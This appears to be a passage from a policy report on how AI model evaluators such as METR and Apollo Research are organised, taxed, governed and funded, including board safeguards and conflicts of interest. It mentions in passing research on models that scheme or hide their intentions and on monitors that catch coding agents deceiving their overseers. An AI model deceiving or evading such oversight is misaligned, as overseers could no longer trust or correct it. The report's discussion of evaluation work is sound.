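This limit still applies when an evaluator works for free. If a charity's researchers spent six months testing a model for Google and gave the results to no one else, donors would have paid for a service to one of the world's richest companies. Charging Google a fee would have reduced the private benefit. The pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report* is much easier to defend. According to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements, METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies and a public report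 of more than 300 pages covering all of them. The labs benefited, but most of what a charity would want to show for the work went to the public.

### When model testing counts as research

Most US evaluators would describe their purpose as scientific, perhaps along with educational or charitable. The Treasury regulations exclude from scientific research the type of work that companies ordinarily do as part of their commercial or industrial operations, such as "the ordinary testing or inspection of materials or products". Labs test their own models before every major release, so an evaluator that sells them more of the same testing risks falling under this exclusion.

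In Revenue Ruling 68-373 (1968), the IRS refused tax exemption to a nonprofit that tested drugs for pharmaceutical companies, which needed the results to get approval from the Food and Drug Administration. The IRS regarded this as ordinary commercial testing. A pre-release model test that a lab commissions in order to launch a product looks uncomfortably similar.

The courts have been more generous to research institutes. In *Midwest Research Institute v. United States* (1983), a federal court accepted a project as scientific research if professionals designed and supervised it to solve a problem by searching for a demonstrable truth. Finding out whether a model hides its intentions would fit that description well, since there is no standard method for it yet. Running the same 500 questions on each new version of a model would not fit it, even if the questions were hard.

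Research must also be in the public interest. Under the regulations, research qualifies if its results are available to the public on equal terms, if it is done for US federal or state government, or if it is directed towards benefiting the public. The last category includes work to obtain scientific information that the researchers publish. A company may pay for this kind of research and own the resulting patents, so a lab's fee does not by itself disqualify the work. The novelty of the investigation and whether anyone outside the lab learns from it matter more than the fee.

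| | New investigation with published results | Routine check with private results |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid | Strong case for scientific research in the public interest | A free service to the lab, which may be too much private benefit |
| Paid | Can still qualify, and the fee is normally untaxed | Ordinary commercial testing, with taxable profits and a risk to the exemption if there is a lot of it |

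METR's public assessments are all unpaid, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, and belong in the upper left of this table. SecureBio's work for Anthropic is harder to place because, as CNA reported, evaluators at its level of access need Anthropic's approval to publish. If Anthropic refused, SecureBio's result would stay private. One private result would hardly endanger the tax exemption of a nonprofit with plenty of public research, but an evaluator whose entire output needed a lab's approval would be at greater risk of losing it.

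The regulations allow an exempt organisation only an insubstantial amount of activity outside its exempt purposes, such as routine commercial testing, but no fixed percentage defines the limit. An organisation that stays within the limit keeps its exemption and pays tax on the profits of the unrelated business. If it charged a lab $500,000 for routine tests that cost $400,000 to run, and had no other unrelated business, it could subtract a standard $1,000 from the $100,000 profit and would owe 21% of the remaining $99,000, or $20,790.

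Section 512 of the tax code exempts some research income even when the research is unrelated to the organisation's purpose. The exemption covers research for US federal and state governments, and all research by universities and hospitals. It also covers all research by an organisation that operates primarily to do fundamental research and makes the results freely available to the public. An evaluator would have trouble relying on that last category, because testing a particular company's models is closer to applied research and the company may have redacted some of the results. It usually won't need the exemption, since income from research that furthers its own purpose is untaxed anyway. The regulations also exclude routine product testing from the meaning of research in section 512, so the exemption doesn't cover it.

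The distinction also matters for work outside the labs. METR earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. The exemption for government research covers only American governments, so this income is presumably untaxed because the work furthers METR's mission, which seems a safe position.

### Testing for public safety

US tax law has a separate exempt purpose, "testing for public safety", that seems to suit evaluators. Congress added it in 1954, after a federal appeals court in 1943 denied tax exemption to Underwriters' Laboratories, which tested electrical goods for manufacturers. The Treasury regulations apply this purpose to testing consumer products, such as electrical products, to find out whether they are safe for the general public.

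A chatbot that anyone can download is arguably a consumer product. That is much harder to argue for a model that only a lab's own engineers use, the kind embedded evaluators most want to examine. In the 1968 drug case, the IRS also rejected the public-safety argument, because a drug awaiting approval was not yet a product for the general public. The same reasoning would count against a public-safety argument for testing models before release.

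US donors could not deduct gifts to an evaluator that qualified only as an organisation testing for public safety. Section 170 of the tax code, which allows the deduction for charitable gifts, repeats most of the purposes in section 501(c)(3) but omits that one. Private foundations could still make grants to the evaluator, but they would have to monitor and report on how it spent them. One advantage is that the evaluator would never have to show broad public support. This status may suit a testing organisation funded by manufacturers' fees, but an evaluator that refuses money from labs needs donors and would be better off qualifying as a scientific organisation.

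### The public support test

The law presumes that a 501(c)(3) organisation is a private foundation unless it can show otherwise. Private foundations pay tax on their investment income, face a near-total ban on transactions with insiders, and are harder for other foundations to fund. Most organisations that rely on gifts and grants avoid this status by passing a public support test, which requires at least one third of their support over five years to come from the public or government.

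Gifts from any one person, company or private foundation count towards that third only up to 2% of the organisation's total support, and close relatives generally count as one donor. Government grants count in full, as do grants from other publicly supported charities unless the original donor earmarked the money for the organisation.

For an evaluator that has received $50 million over five years, including $38 million from one private foundation, the 2% limit is $1 million.

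| Source | Amount received | Amount that counts as public support |
|---|---|---|
| One private foundation | $38 million | $1 million |
| Twenty unrelated donors giving $400,000 each | $8 million | $8 million |
| US government grants | $4 million | $4 million |
| Total | $50 million | $13 million |

Public support is 26% of total support, so the evaluator fails the one-third test. It would have passed if it had raised about $5.4 million more from small donors. It would also have passed if the large foundation had given $26.3 million instead of $38 million. Total support would then have been $38.3 million, the 2% limit $766,000, and public support about $12.77 million, which is one third of the total.

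The evaluator would not have to return money, because an organisation with at least 10% public support can qualify by a second route if it continuously tries to attract public funding and other facts, such as a board that represents the community, count in its favour. It may also be able to exclude an unusually large and unexpected gift from the calculation. A new organisation generally has its first five years to build public support, and an established one that fails both routes loses its status only if it fails again the following year.

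Fees from labs would not help much. This test ignores fees that an organisation earns by carrying out its exempt purpose. An alternative test counts them, but only up to $5,000 or 1% of the year's support, whichever is greater, from each customer that is not a public charity, so three or four labs as customers would add very little for an evaluator.

Passing the test is weak evidence that an evaluator is independent of its main funder. If the $38 million had come from a single publicly supported charity that chose its own grantees, all of it would count, and public support would be 100%. The evaluator would still be in serious trouble if that charity stopped giving.

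### Public benefit corporations

A public benefit corporation (PBC) can raise money from investors, who may share in its profits. Apollo, for example, raised its first investment round from a group led by 50Y, and it still expects philanthropy to fund some of its research and governance work. A PBC pays corporate income tax, and individual donors generally cannot deduct gifts to it. A foundation may fund a PBC's charitable work, but must make sure the money goes to that work and does not subsidise investors.

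According to McDonnell and Rozenshtein, the basic legal norm for an ordinary Delaware company is to maximise shareholders' financial returns, although courts give directors a lot of room to consider other things. Delaware's public benefit corporation (PBC) statute instead requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. An evaluator might name reducing risks from advanced AI as its public benefit.

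The statute does not assign weights to the three interests. If a lab offered a large contract on condition that the evaluator publish nothing, the directors could refuse it to protect the public benefit, and an investor would find it hard to sue them. They could also accept it, perhaps because the fee would pay for public research. Either decision satisfies the statute if the directors are informed and have no personal stake, and if at least some people of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it.

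A Delaware PBC must send its shareholders a statement at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit. The statement must cover the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of success. The company need not publish the statement or have anyone check it, though its certificate of incorporation can require both. An evaluator that wanted outsiders to take its PBC status seriously could easily add those requirements.

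Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and they must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. For a listed company the threshold is 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. A member of the public who relied on a misleading evaluation, an employee without shares, and a foundation that only made a grant have no claim under this duty.

This enforcement is weak because the people who can sue are mostly those who gain when the company puts profit first. McDonnell and Rozenshtein conclude that a benefit corporation can use public benefit as a pretext for pursuing profit, and that its legal duties would do little to stop it. They were writing about labs, but their argument applies equally to companies that test models. Enforcement is somewhat stronger if investors who care about the mission hold more than 2% of the shares, as they easily could in a small company.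 Even then, they would have to prove in court that a decision failed a very forgiving standard.

PBC status is therefore most useful to directors who already want to protect the mission, because it gives them a legal defence when they turn down money. It does little to make other directors protect the mission. Knowing who appoints an evaluator's directors helps a reader judge which kind it has.

### Ordinary companies

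An ordinary company has no enforceable public mission unless its charter includes one. Accenture, which Anthropic is paying to provide embedded evaluators, is a listed company of this kind, so most of the public's protection has to come from the contract between them.

Contracts are an imperfect substitute for a legal form that protects an evaluator's independence. A lab and an evaluation company can agree on a fixed fee, a right to publish and a ban on sales staff joining the evaluation. But usually only the parties can enforce a contract, and a lab is unlikely to sue an evaluator for being too lenient. The parties could give an outside body, such as a government institute, the right to enforce the terms on independence.

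One advantage of contracting with a large company is that it can afford to pay damages. If a ten-person nonprofit leaked a model's weights, the lab could win in court and recover almost nothing. This depends more on size and insurance than on legal form, so a small PBC would be no better placed than a small charity. If a large company's subsidiary signs the agreement, the parent is generally not liable unless it has given a guarantee, so a lab counting on the parent's money should ask for one.

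### University units

A research centre at a university is usually part of the university and cannot make its own contracts. The professor in charge negotiates the scientific terms, but a central research office signs the contract, and the university is liable for breaches. The university's lawyers may take months over terms that a small nonprofit would accept in a week. Its IT department and administrators also make it harder to keep material confidential, as a fiscal sponsor's do, but on a much larger scale.

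Universities have a stronger tradition of publishing than organisations of any other legal form. Many refuse contracts that let a sponsor block publication, though they commonly allow a short delay for the sponsor to check for confidential information. US export rules give them another reason to refuse, because the rules generally do not restrict the results of fundamental research that the researchers are free to publish. A company can still review a paper for accidental disclosure of its secrets. But if the university gives the company a general power to withhold results, the work loses this exclusion, and the university might need a government licence before a foreign student could see certain technical information.

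Tax and funding are simpler for an evaluator hosted by a university than for an independent nonprofit. A US university qualifies as a public charity without passing the public support test, and its research income is exempt from unrelated business income tax even when a lab pays for the research. But the evaluator does not control who else funds its host. A computer science department may accept a lab's grants, free computing and sponsored professorships while another team at the university evaluates that lab's models.

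If a lab shares documents with a public university in the US, state open-records laws may allow a journalist or competitor to request them. Many of these laws exempt trade secrets, but a lab will want to know how the exemption works before it shares a draft risk report.

### UK forms

In Britain, charity is a legal status that organisations with different structures can hold. An organisation in England and Wales is a charity if all its purposes are charitable and for the public benefit. Many charities are companies limited by guarantee or charitable incorporated organisations, a structure that Parliament created specifically for charities. Both can sign contracts in their own names. In an unincorporated charity, such as a simple trust, the trustees must sign instead and may be personally liable, which is too great a risk in an agreement that covers a lab's secrets.

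The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, can investigate a charity and remove its trustees. The Attorney General can also bring proceedings, as can people with a sufficient interest in the charity if they get permission. This is formally stronger enforcement than a Delaware PBC faces, because none of these parties has to own shares. But the Commission oversees well over 100,000 charities and is no more likely than the IRS to check the quality of an AI evaluation.

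The Commission expects a research charity to investigate something worth knowing and to make the useful results available to the public, so private advice to a company is not enough, and confidential testing for a lab causes much the same difficulty as in the US. A charity that wants to sell routine tests normally sets up a trading company to sign the contract with the lab. The trading company pays tax on its profits or donates them to the charity. The charity can also reclaim basic-rate tax on ordinary gifts from UK taxpayers through Gift Aid, which turns a £100 donation into £125.

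A company limited by guarantee has members instead of shareholders. Each member promises to pay a small sum, often £1, if the company closes with debts. Whether the company is a nonprofit depends on its articles of association, the document that sets its internal rules. Unless the articles forbid it, members may be able to receive profits. Members with 75% of the votes can normally change the articles, so if an evaluator relied on this form alone, its members could remove its protections. Registering the company as a charity fixes most of these problems.

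A community interest company (CIC) lies between an ordinary company and a charity. It must carry on activities that a reasonable person might consider to benefit the community, and it files a public report on them each year. An asset lock prevents it from transferring its assets for less than they are worth, except to a charity or another body with a similar lock. A CIC with shares can pay dividends to private investors, but the total generally cannot exceed 35% of its distributable profits.

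The CIC regulator can investigate a company and, in serious cases, replace its directors, though it calls itself a light-touch regulator. A CIC cannot be a charity, so it gets no Gift Aid and pays ordinary corporation tax. For an evaluator that expects to earn fees and wants a credible limit on profits, a CIC has some advantage over a Delaware PBC, which has no dividend cap, asset lock or dedicated regulator. The CIC's dividend cap would put off investors who hope for large returns.

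### The forms that labs chose in 2026

The evaluators that labs picked in late 2026 differ in legal form, which suggests that labs don't care strongly about it. Anthropic named METR, SecureBio and Accenture in October, and OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in November.

| Evaluator | Chosen by | Legal form | Basis for the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic and OpenAI | Nonprofit corporation | Its own website and its law firm |
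| SecureBio | Anthropic | Nonprofit | CNA's report, without confirmation from SecureBio's site |
| Accenture, through its AI business Faculty | Anthropic | Ordinary listed company | Accenture's stock-market listing; Faculty's own form unconfirmed |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | PBC | Its own announcement |
| Transluce | OpenAI | 501(c)(3) organisation | Its own website |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | For-profit company, exact type unconfirmed | Inferred from OpenAI's reported interest in buying it |

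Three of the six organisations are nonprofits and three are for-profit. Anthropic was in early discussions with Hugging Face, which would be a fourth for-profit. An organisation of almost any legal form could meet Anthropic's criteria of expertise and independence, and legal form did not determine how much access an evaluator received. METR and SecureBio are both nonprofits, but Anthropic gave METR employee-like access and put SecureBio in the most restricted of its three tiers.

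Six cases are too few to settle the question, particularly as the labs had already worked with several of these organisations and may have returned to people they trusted. The table also includes no university unit, sponsored project or UK charity. Labs may find those forms awkward because the researchers come with a large host institution. It is equally possible that few such teams have the skills and security for embedded work, or want to do it.

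The terms of one pilot suggest that labs look more closely at individuals than at an organisation's legal form. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must review and approve each member of the embedded team in advance, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These terms apply even though Transluce is a nonprofit.

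## Boards, mission safeguards and changes of form

OpenAI can vet the researchers Transluce sends to its offices, but Transluce's board chooses who runs Transluce. An incorporated evaluator's board appoints the chief executive, sets their pay and can dismiss them. It also approves the budget and the conflict-of-interest rules, and applies those rules to the chief executive, who cannot credibly judge their own conflicts.

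The board matters most when a lab dislikes a finding. Suppose a lab asks an evaluator to drop a paragraph the day before publication and hints that the next project is in doubt. The chief executive must weigh that paragraph against staff jobs. The board can make this easier by deciding beforehand that any request to change a conclusion goes to a director, and by keeping enough money in reserve for the organisation to survive if a lab stops working with it. It can also give researchers a way to reach a director if the chief executive wants to remove the paragraph. For example, a director with no part in METR's relationship with OpenAI could have reviewed the redactions in the Hugging Face report.

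Confidentiality makes this harder. Apollo Research limits sensitive information to as few people as practical, and a lab's agreement may not let directors see the evidence at all. Directors can still ask who requested a change, what reason the lab gave and whether the researchers agreed. To settle a dispute about the evidence itself, the evaluator needs at least one director covered by the confidentiality agreement, which is easier to ask for before signing than during a dispute.

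A board can also find that it is unable to enforce a decision it has the legal power to make. In November 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. An evaluator's board could likewise have to reverse a dismissal if the staff or the main funder sided with the chief executive.

### Independent directors

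An independent director is a board member with no job, significant financial interest or close personal tie that would give them a reason to side with the people they oversee. The New York Stock Exchange does not count someone as independent if they have worked for the company in the past three years. An evaluator's directors also need to be independent of labs, because someone with no ties to the evaluator's management could still own shares in the company under review.

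METR's board shows why independence from management and independence from labs are separate questions. Emma Abele helped set up METR, has been on leave since February 2025, and remains an adviser and board member, according to her METR profile. Under the stock exchange's rule, which doesn't apply to nonprofits, she would be too close to management, though her profile mentions no tie to a lab. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, another AI safety institute, lists METR among the boards he sits on. He is outside METR's management, but he would have a conflict if FAR.AI wanted work from a lab that METR was criticising.

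A test of independence should also cover a director's household. METR's 2024 profile *Holden Karnofsky* disclosed that Karnofsky, a senior figure at the funder Open Philanthropy, was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Someone in that position can give an evaluator useful advice but should not vote on a disputed finding about either company.

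Nonprofit and for-profit boards answer to different people. The Charity Commission's *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD*, a register entry for a British AI safety charity, describes trustees as controlling a charity on behalf of its beneficiaries. AI safety research benefits nearly everyone, but these beneficiaries do not elect the board, so a director who approves a weak report will probably remain on it.

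In a for-profit company, the shareholders elect the directors. Under Delaware's default rules, holders of a majority of the shares can also remove a director without cause, so a director who defends a finding that costs the company money can lose their seat over it. But if the charter gives one class of shares the right to elect a particular director, only that class can remove that director without cause.

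### Apollo's conversion

Apollo Research launched in May 2023 with eight researchers and engineers, sponsored by Rethink Priorities. It told potential donors it planned to leave its sponsor within 6 to 12 months and might become a PBC, depending on how much philanthropic money was available and whether it could find a product that would sell and increase safety. It thought full funding from philanthropy or governments would be ideal. It warned that trying to maximise profits from services such as auditing would create "obvious perverse incentives".

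Apollo Research took almost 32 months to leave. When it announced its conversion on 20 January 2026, it reported fast-growing demand for its research and evaluations, which it thought a nonprofit would struggle to meet at scale. It also argued that safety research and tools lagged far behind the risks, and that catching up would take a much larger organisation. It expected frontier AI safety to become a large market and wanted to help shape it, starting with tools that monitor AI coding agents.

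Apollo's stronger reason for converting was its product, which needs investment before it earns anything. The argument about scale is also plausible, since evaluators compete with very rich companies for staff. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Beth Barnes says METR has to compete directly with labs for talent. But METR has remained a nonprofit, and both Anthropic and OpenAI chose it as an embedded evaluator.

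That investment was part of the seed round, a startup's first substantial sale of shares. Nine other investors joined 50Y, and Apollo was offered more money than it accepted. Apollo has not published how much it raised or what share of the company the investors now own.

The new company also bought intellectual property from the nonprofit at an outside firm's valuation. Donors had paid for much of that work. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research general support* records one grant of $2,178,700. If the company had paid too little, its investors would have profited from charitable gifts. When a US charity sells to insiders, tax rules presume the price was fair if people without a conflict of interest approved it in advance, relied on an appraisal or comparable sales, and recorded their reasons at the time. Apollo has not published the price, the valuer's name or who approved the sale for the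 nonprofit, so outsiders cannot check whether the sale met that standard.

In January 2026 Apollo had not decided what would happen to the nonprofit. It aimed to spend the remaining funds on the nonprofit's mission, for example on building up the field of evaluations, the science of scheming or policy on loss of control. Some of that work overlaps with the company's. If the nonprofit paid the company to do it, people without a stake in the company ought to approve the payment, as with the sale.

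Apollo's early notice was fair to donors because foundations that objected to a conversion could ask for conditions or refuse to give. But notice alone did not entitle donors to any of the gains if the company succeeded.

### What the mission seats can block

Apollo reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who must be independent of the company and its funders. They have a special mandate to put the mission ahead of other considerations. The board had three seats in January 2026. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress.

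Under Delaware's default rules, each director has one vote and a majority of those present decides. If these rules apply to Apollo and everyone votes, the mission directors' power depends on how many other directors they can persuade.

| Seats on the board | Mission directors | Votes needed to pass a decision | Other directors needed to block it | Other directors needed to pass one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
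| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

On the three-seat board, the other two directors can outvote Kokotajlo on anything, including replacing the chief executive, weakening the conflict policy or withholding a report. Four directors could do the same on a six-seat board, although the two mission directors could block them by winning over one colleague, because a 3–3 tie defeats a proposal. The safeguard is weakest on a five-seat board, where a single mission director needs two allies to block a proposal.

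The special mandate does not change this arithmetic. It lets a mission director vote against profit without much fear of an investor lawsuit, but PBC law already gives every director most of that protection.

A lone mission director still has some power. A Delaware board can act without a meeting only if every director consents, so one director can force the board to meet by refusing. Directors can also inspect company records and resign in protest, though confidentiality may limit what they can say about it. These powers help against hasty or secret decisions but not against a determined majority. A mission director also cannot stop investors from selling their own shares to a lab, unless the charter or a shareholders' agreement restricts those sales.

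The strength of the safeguard depends on facts that Apollo has not published, most importantly who appoints and removes the mission directors. If ordinary shareholders do, they could replace a director who became inconvenient. Apollo also has not published whether its charter guarantees the seats, whether any decision requires a mission director's consent, or whether mission directors may own shares in Apollo or a lab. Its independence test covers the company and its funders but does not mention the labs Apollo evaluates. Apollo may count labs as funders because they pay it fees, but a rule this important should name them.

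In July 2026 Apollo Research's team page listed Kokotajlo as the only member of the board of directors, alongside three members of an advisory board. Apollo had promised in January to keep working on further governance mechanisms, but no post listed on its blog up to 1 October announced one.

Apollo could give its mission directors much more power by requiring that at least one of them consent to a few decisions, such as changing the conflict policy, withholding a finding at a lab's request or merging with a lab. A merger with a lab is a realistic possibility, given OpenAI's reported interest in buying Goodfire. An outside body would also need the right to choose the mission directors. Otherwise, shareholders could appoint people who would consent.

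### Luthien, GovAI and METR

Luthien, a small AI safety organisation that wanted to sell tools for coding agents, cited Apollo's example when it converted from a nonprofit to a Delaware PBC. Its main reason was speed. It had joined Seldon Lab, a startup programme that accepts only for-profits, while still waiting for the IRS to decide on its tax-deductible status, and it considered grants too slow for such a fast-growing market. Luthien contacted everyone who had funded the nonprofit and dealt with each grant separately. The new company had no intellectual property to buy because the founders had assigned theirs directly to it.

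Luthien's charter addresses the question that Apollo has left open. It provides for a mission director elected by a separate "Mission Guardian Entity", much as an outside trust elects some of Anthropic's directors. But Luthien has postponed the appointment with no deadline, so the seat does not yet protect the mission. For now, the two founders control the company through shares that carry seven times the usual votes. If all other shares carry one vote each, the founders keep a majority of the votes as long as they own more than an eighth of the company. This protects the mission from investors but not from the founders, although both founders have signed pledges to uphold it.

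The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which researches AI policy, became a nonprofit for a different reason. It began as part of the University of Oxford, where its status depended on its director, Allan Dafoe, holding a university appointment. In 2021 Dafoe had the chance to take a senior job at DeepMind, but the university would not let him hold both posts. GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit* explains that the group chose to leave, partly because it also expected less bureaucracy outside the university.

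After the move, a university rule that had prevented the conflict of interest no longer applied, and GovAI had to write its own. A commenter on the announcement objected that a DeepMind employee would help lead research on regulating companies like DeepMind. GovAI replied that people with clear conflicts would recuse themselves, and that it wanted a board on which neither industry, policy nor academia had a majority. GovAI's *Conflict of interest* later required people with a moderate conflict to stay out of the decision, and people with a strong one to keep their opinions to themselves as well. The second requirement is stricter than ordinary recusal, which may still let a senior person influence colleagues before they vote. Dafoe was an obvious test case because he chaired the advisory board, which was due to become GovAI's governing board once GovAI left its temporary fiscal sponsor.

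By November 2026 that risk had largely gone. GovAI's *Team* lists four directors, none of whom works at a lab, and lists Dafoe only as an affiliate. Two of the directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman, so they have seen first-hand how hard it can be to use a board's powers. GovAI is now a 501(c)(3) organisation with a British subsidiary.

METR's change was simpler than any of these because it involved no investors and the work stayed within charities. METR began as Barnes's evaluation project at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, and became a separate nonprofit after what METR called an incubation period.

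Having its own board has since become more valuable to METR, because Christiano has joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. If METR were still a project in an organisation he led, someone who oversees OpenAI would also be in charge of its evaluator. Because METR is separate, its readers need only consider a past working relationship.

### Selling products to the labs under evaluation

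Apollo's product, Watcher, blocks or redirects coding agents that misbehave and analyses their past actions. Apollo Research's *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI* reports that by December 2026 Watcher was monitoring trillions of tokens a month for large companies and fast-growing startups. Apollo has not said publicly whether any lab it evaluates is a customer, but it plans to start with companies at the frontier of building or using AI agents, which would include labs.

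Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, gives the fullest defence of such products in *The case for AGI safety products* (2026). He argues that they are worthwhile only if customers pay for the same things that reduce extreme risks, and that monitoring probably meets this condition. For example, a business that buys a monitor to stop an agent leaking passwords gives Apollo practice at catching agents that deceive their overseers. Hobbhahn admits that the argument depends heavily on future dangerous systems resembling today's. Products also bring in real-world data and faster access to money for computing. He accepts that products would be "an actively bad idea" if what customers buy did not overlap with what improves safety, and that this overlap is not yet proven in practice.

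One reader of *The case for AGI safety products* worried that monitors might make AI more profitable without making it safer. Hobbhahn replied that Apollo's monitors were unlikely to speed up frontier development much. Selling monitors could also give Apollo, as an evaluator, a reason to be lenient with labs that buy them, even if the monitors work perfectly. Apollo's published conflict rules, which predate the conversion, don't clearly cover this, since a subscription to Watcher is neither a grant nor an investment.

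Selling monitors also gives Apollo an incentive in the other direction, to write alarming reports, because demand for Watcher should rise if companies worry more about misbehaving agents. A lab could fairly object to this, and could also worry that evaluators would pass what they learn about its internal monitoring to Apollo's product team.

Apollo's main reply is that it has built a separate product arm, but that arm is only partly separate from its evaluation work. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes a scheming research team, which runs evaluations with labs, and a monitoring team, whose research and product subteams "feed into each other". That exchange does little harm if the monitoring researchers don't evaluate customers. The separation that matters is between the people who judge labs and the people who sell to them. Both teams deal with OpenAI. Apollo's monitoring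 researchers have tested a review feature of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Apollo is also an embedded evaluator at OpenAI. The two teams also share a chief executive and a board.

Ownership could weaken the separation further. Startups usually give staff shares or options, and an evaluator who owned part of Apollo would gain from Watcher's sales even if they never spoke to a customer. Apollo could pay evaluators entirely in cash, but that would make it harder to compete for staff. It could instead refuse to sell Watcher to any lab it evaluates. This would remove the most direct conflict, and Apollo might lose little revenue if most customers are ordinary businesses.

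Short of that, Apollo could publish which of the labs it evaluates also buy from it, and what share of its revenue they provide. It could keep evaluators' files where product staff cannot open them and have an outside auditor check the access records. It could also let a mission director, rather than the chief executive, settle any dispute over a report on a customer. The best evidence of its independence would be a report that criticised a paying lab as severely as a second evaluator did after examining the same material.

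## Who pays for the work

Apollo would have less reason to sell monitors if evaluations alone could fund a large research organisation. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says evaluators need "a viable business model" and asks who will pay for their work.

Some organisations combine several sources of income. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, relies mostly on donations but also does paid work for labs, investors and governments (Epoch AI, *Funders*). The main difference between these sources is who could stop paying after an unwelcome report.

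| Source of money | Example | Who could stop paying | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts | METR | Donors | Fundraising, and often reliance on a few foundations |
| Market-rate fees that do not depend on results | Apollo Research | The lab, by not hiring the evaluator again | Pressure to keep a customer |
| A lab's contract with a commercial firm | Accenture | The lab, which may also withdraw other business | Wider commercial ties |
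| Government contracts | METR and Epoch AI, for part of their income | The government | Political priorities and sometimes secrecy |
| A common fund that labs pay into | Proposed only | The fund's managers, or labs that leave it | Rival labs have to cooperate |

### METR's refusal of fees

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments and is funded by donations, apart from a small contract with the European AI Office. METR's *Why donate?* rules out gifts "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". This is stricter than METR's earlier position. In a 2025 fundraising appeal, Barnes wrote that METR was open to donations from lab employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. The current wording doesn't mention former employees, who may still own shares in a lab.

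METR says it relies on donors to stay independent and to choose its own research. Part of its job is to challenge labs' arguments that their models are safe, and a fee would give it a reason to be lenient with a customer. Its best-known research measures how quickly the length of tasks that AI agents can complete is growing, across models from many companies over several years. A lab that wanted its next model tested would have had little reason to pay for that research.

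Refusing fees is expensive for METR because it competes with the labs for the same people, and Barnes said in the 2025 appeal that fundraising limited hiring to some degree. METR promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, METR advertised salaries of up to $503,000 in 2026.

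METR has nevertheless raised a lot of money. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a funding initiative housed at TED, the conference organisation. This was METR's share of a $38 million project with RAND to develop tests for dangerous capabilities. Business Standard reports that METR has since secured commitments of about $71 million over six months. METR's website lists many of its donors but not the amounts they gave, so the $71 million figure comes from press reports, which leave unclear how much METR has received and over how many years donors will pay the rest.

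If the $71 million figure is right, money is not METR's most urgent problem. Paying all of its roughly 35 employees the top advertised salary would cost about $17.6 million a year, so the commitments would cover four years of salaries, before taxes, benefits and computing. Barnes told Business Insider that METR was short of talent, not money. But METR raised these commitments in a year when AI incidents were front-page news, and a smaller evaluator without its reputation could not count on doing the same.

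Donations can also leave an organisation dependent on one funder. Epoch AI's website gives amounts for donations totalling about $50.1 million, of which $47.8 million, or 95%, came from Coefficient Giving. The foundation's share of Epoch's total income must be lower, because Epoch also has paid contracts, but Epoch doesn't publish their value. Losing Coefficient Giving would still hurt Epoch far more than losing any single lab as a customer. METR lists more donors but doesn't give amounts, so a reader can't tell whether its funding is less concentrated.

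### Whether free tokens are payment

METR takes no money from labs but uses a lot of their products for free. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* says METR gets free computing credits from the major AI companies "in exchange for helping to test their models". If so, the credits are payment in kind. But METR describes them as access that it uses for evaluations, research and engineering, and says it accepts no compensation for its assessments.

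Both descriptions are partly right. Tokens for testing the supplier's own model only cover a cost of the test, but several labs also give METR free access for research between evaluations. Suppose METR's engineers used $1 million of Anthropic's tokens in a year to write METR's own software. Without them, METR would have to spend $1 million of its donors' money or do less. METR would refuse a cheque for the same amount from Anthropic, so there seems to be little reason to treat the tokens differently.

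Tokens give a lab less influence over an organisation than cash does, because METR cannot use them to pay staff or build up a reserve. They also cost the lab less than their list price, so their value to METR is a poor measure of the lab's generosity.

METR has $71 million in commitments, so it could probably afford to buy the tokens it now gets free. Gyges estimates that these tokens are worth millions of dollars. The Hugging Face investigation used about $400,000 of credits, and one investigation of that size every month would cost $4.8 million a year. This would be a serious expense, and METR would have to spend less on other work or raise more money.

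The greater loss would be access to unreleased models, which no donor can buy. If a lab stopped cooperating entirely, METR would have to wait until each model was released and then use it as an ordinary customer. METR could still publish comparisons between companies, but it could no longer warn anyone about a model before its release.

METR could reduce the problem by accepting a lab's free tokens only for work on that lab's models and buying the rest at list price. It could also publish, every year, the value of the tokens it receives from each lab. METR would still depend on labs for access, but the two steps together would make its claim to take no payment from them much easier to defend.

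### Apollo's case for charging

Apollo Research wants evaluation to become a functioning industry, modelled on larger, established ones, in which evaluators are paid fairly. It therefore generally asks its clients to pay fair market value, at least until the field matures and other arrangements look promising.

One argument for this policy is that free evaluations subsidise labs. If a foundation pays $500,000 for tests that a lab would otherwise have bought, the lab saves that money and the foundation has less to spend on research that nobody else will fund. Epoch AI gives this reason for charging at least as much as industry consultants, and it spends any profit mainly on its public research. Income from fees also grows with demand. If labs release twice as many models, an evaluator that charges for each test can hire more people, whereas METR has to persuade donors to give more.

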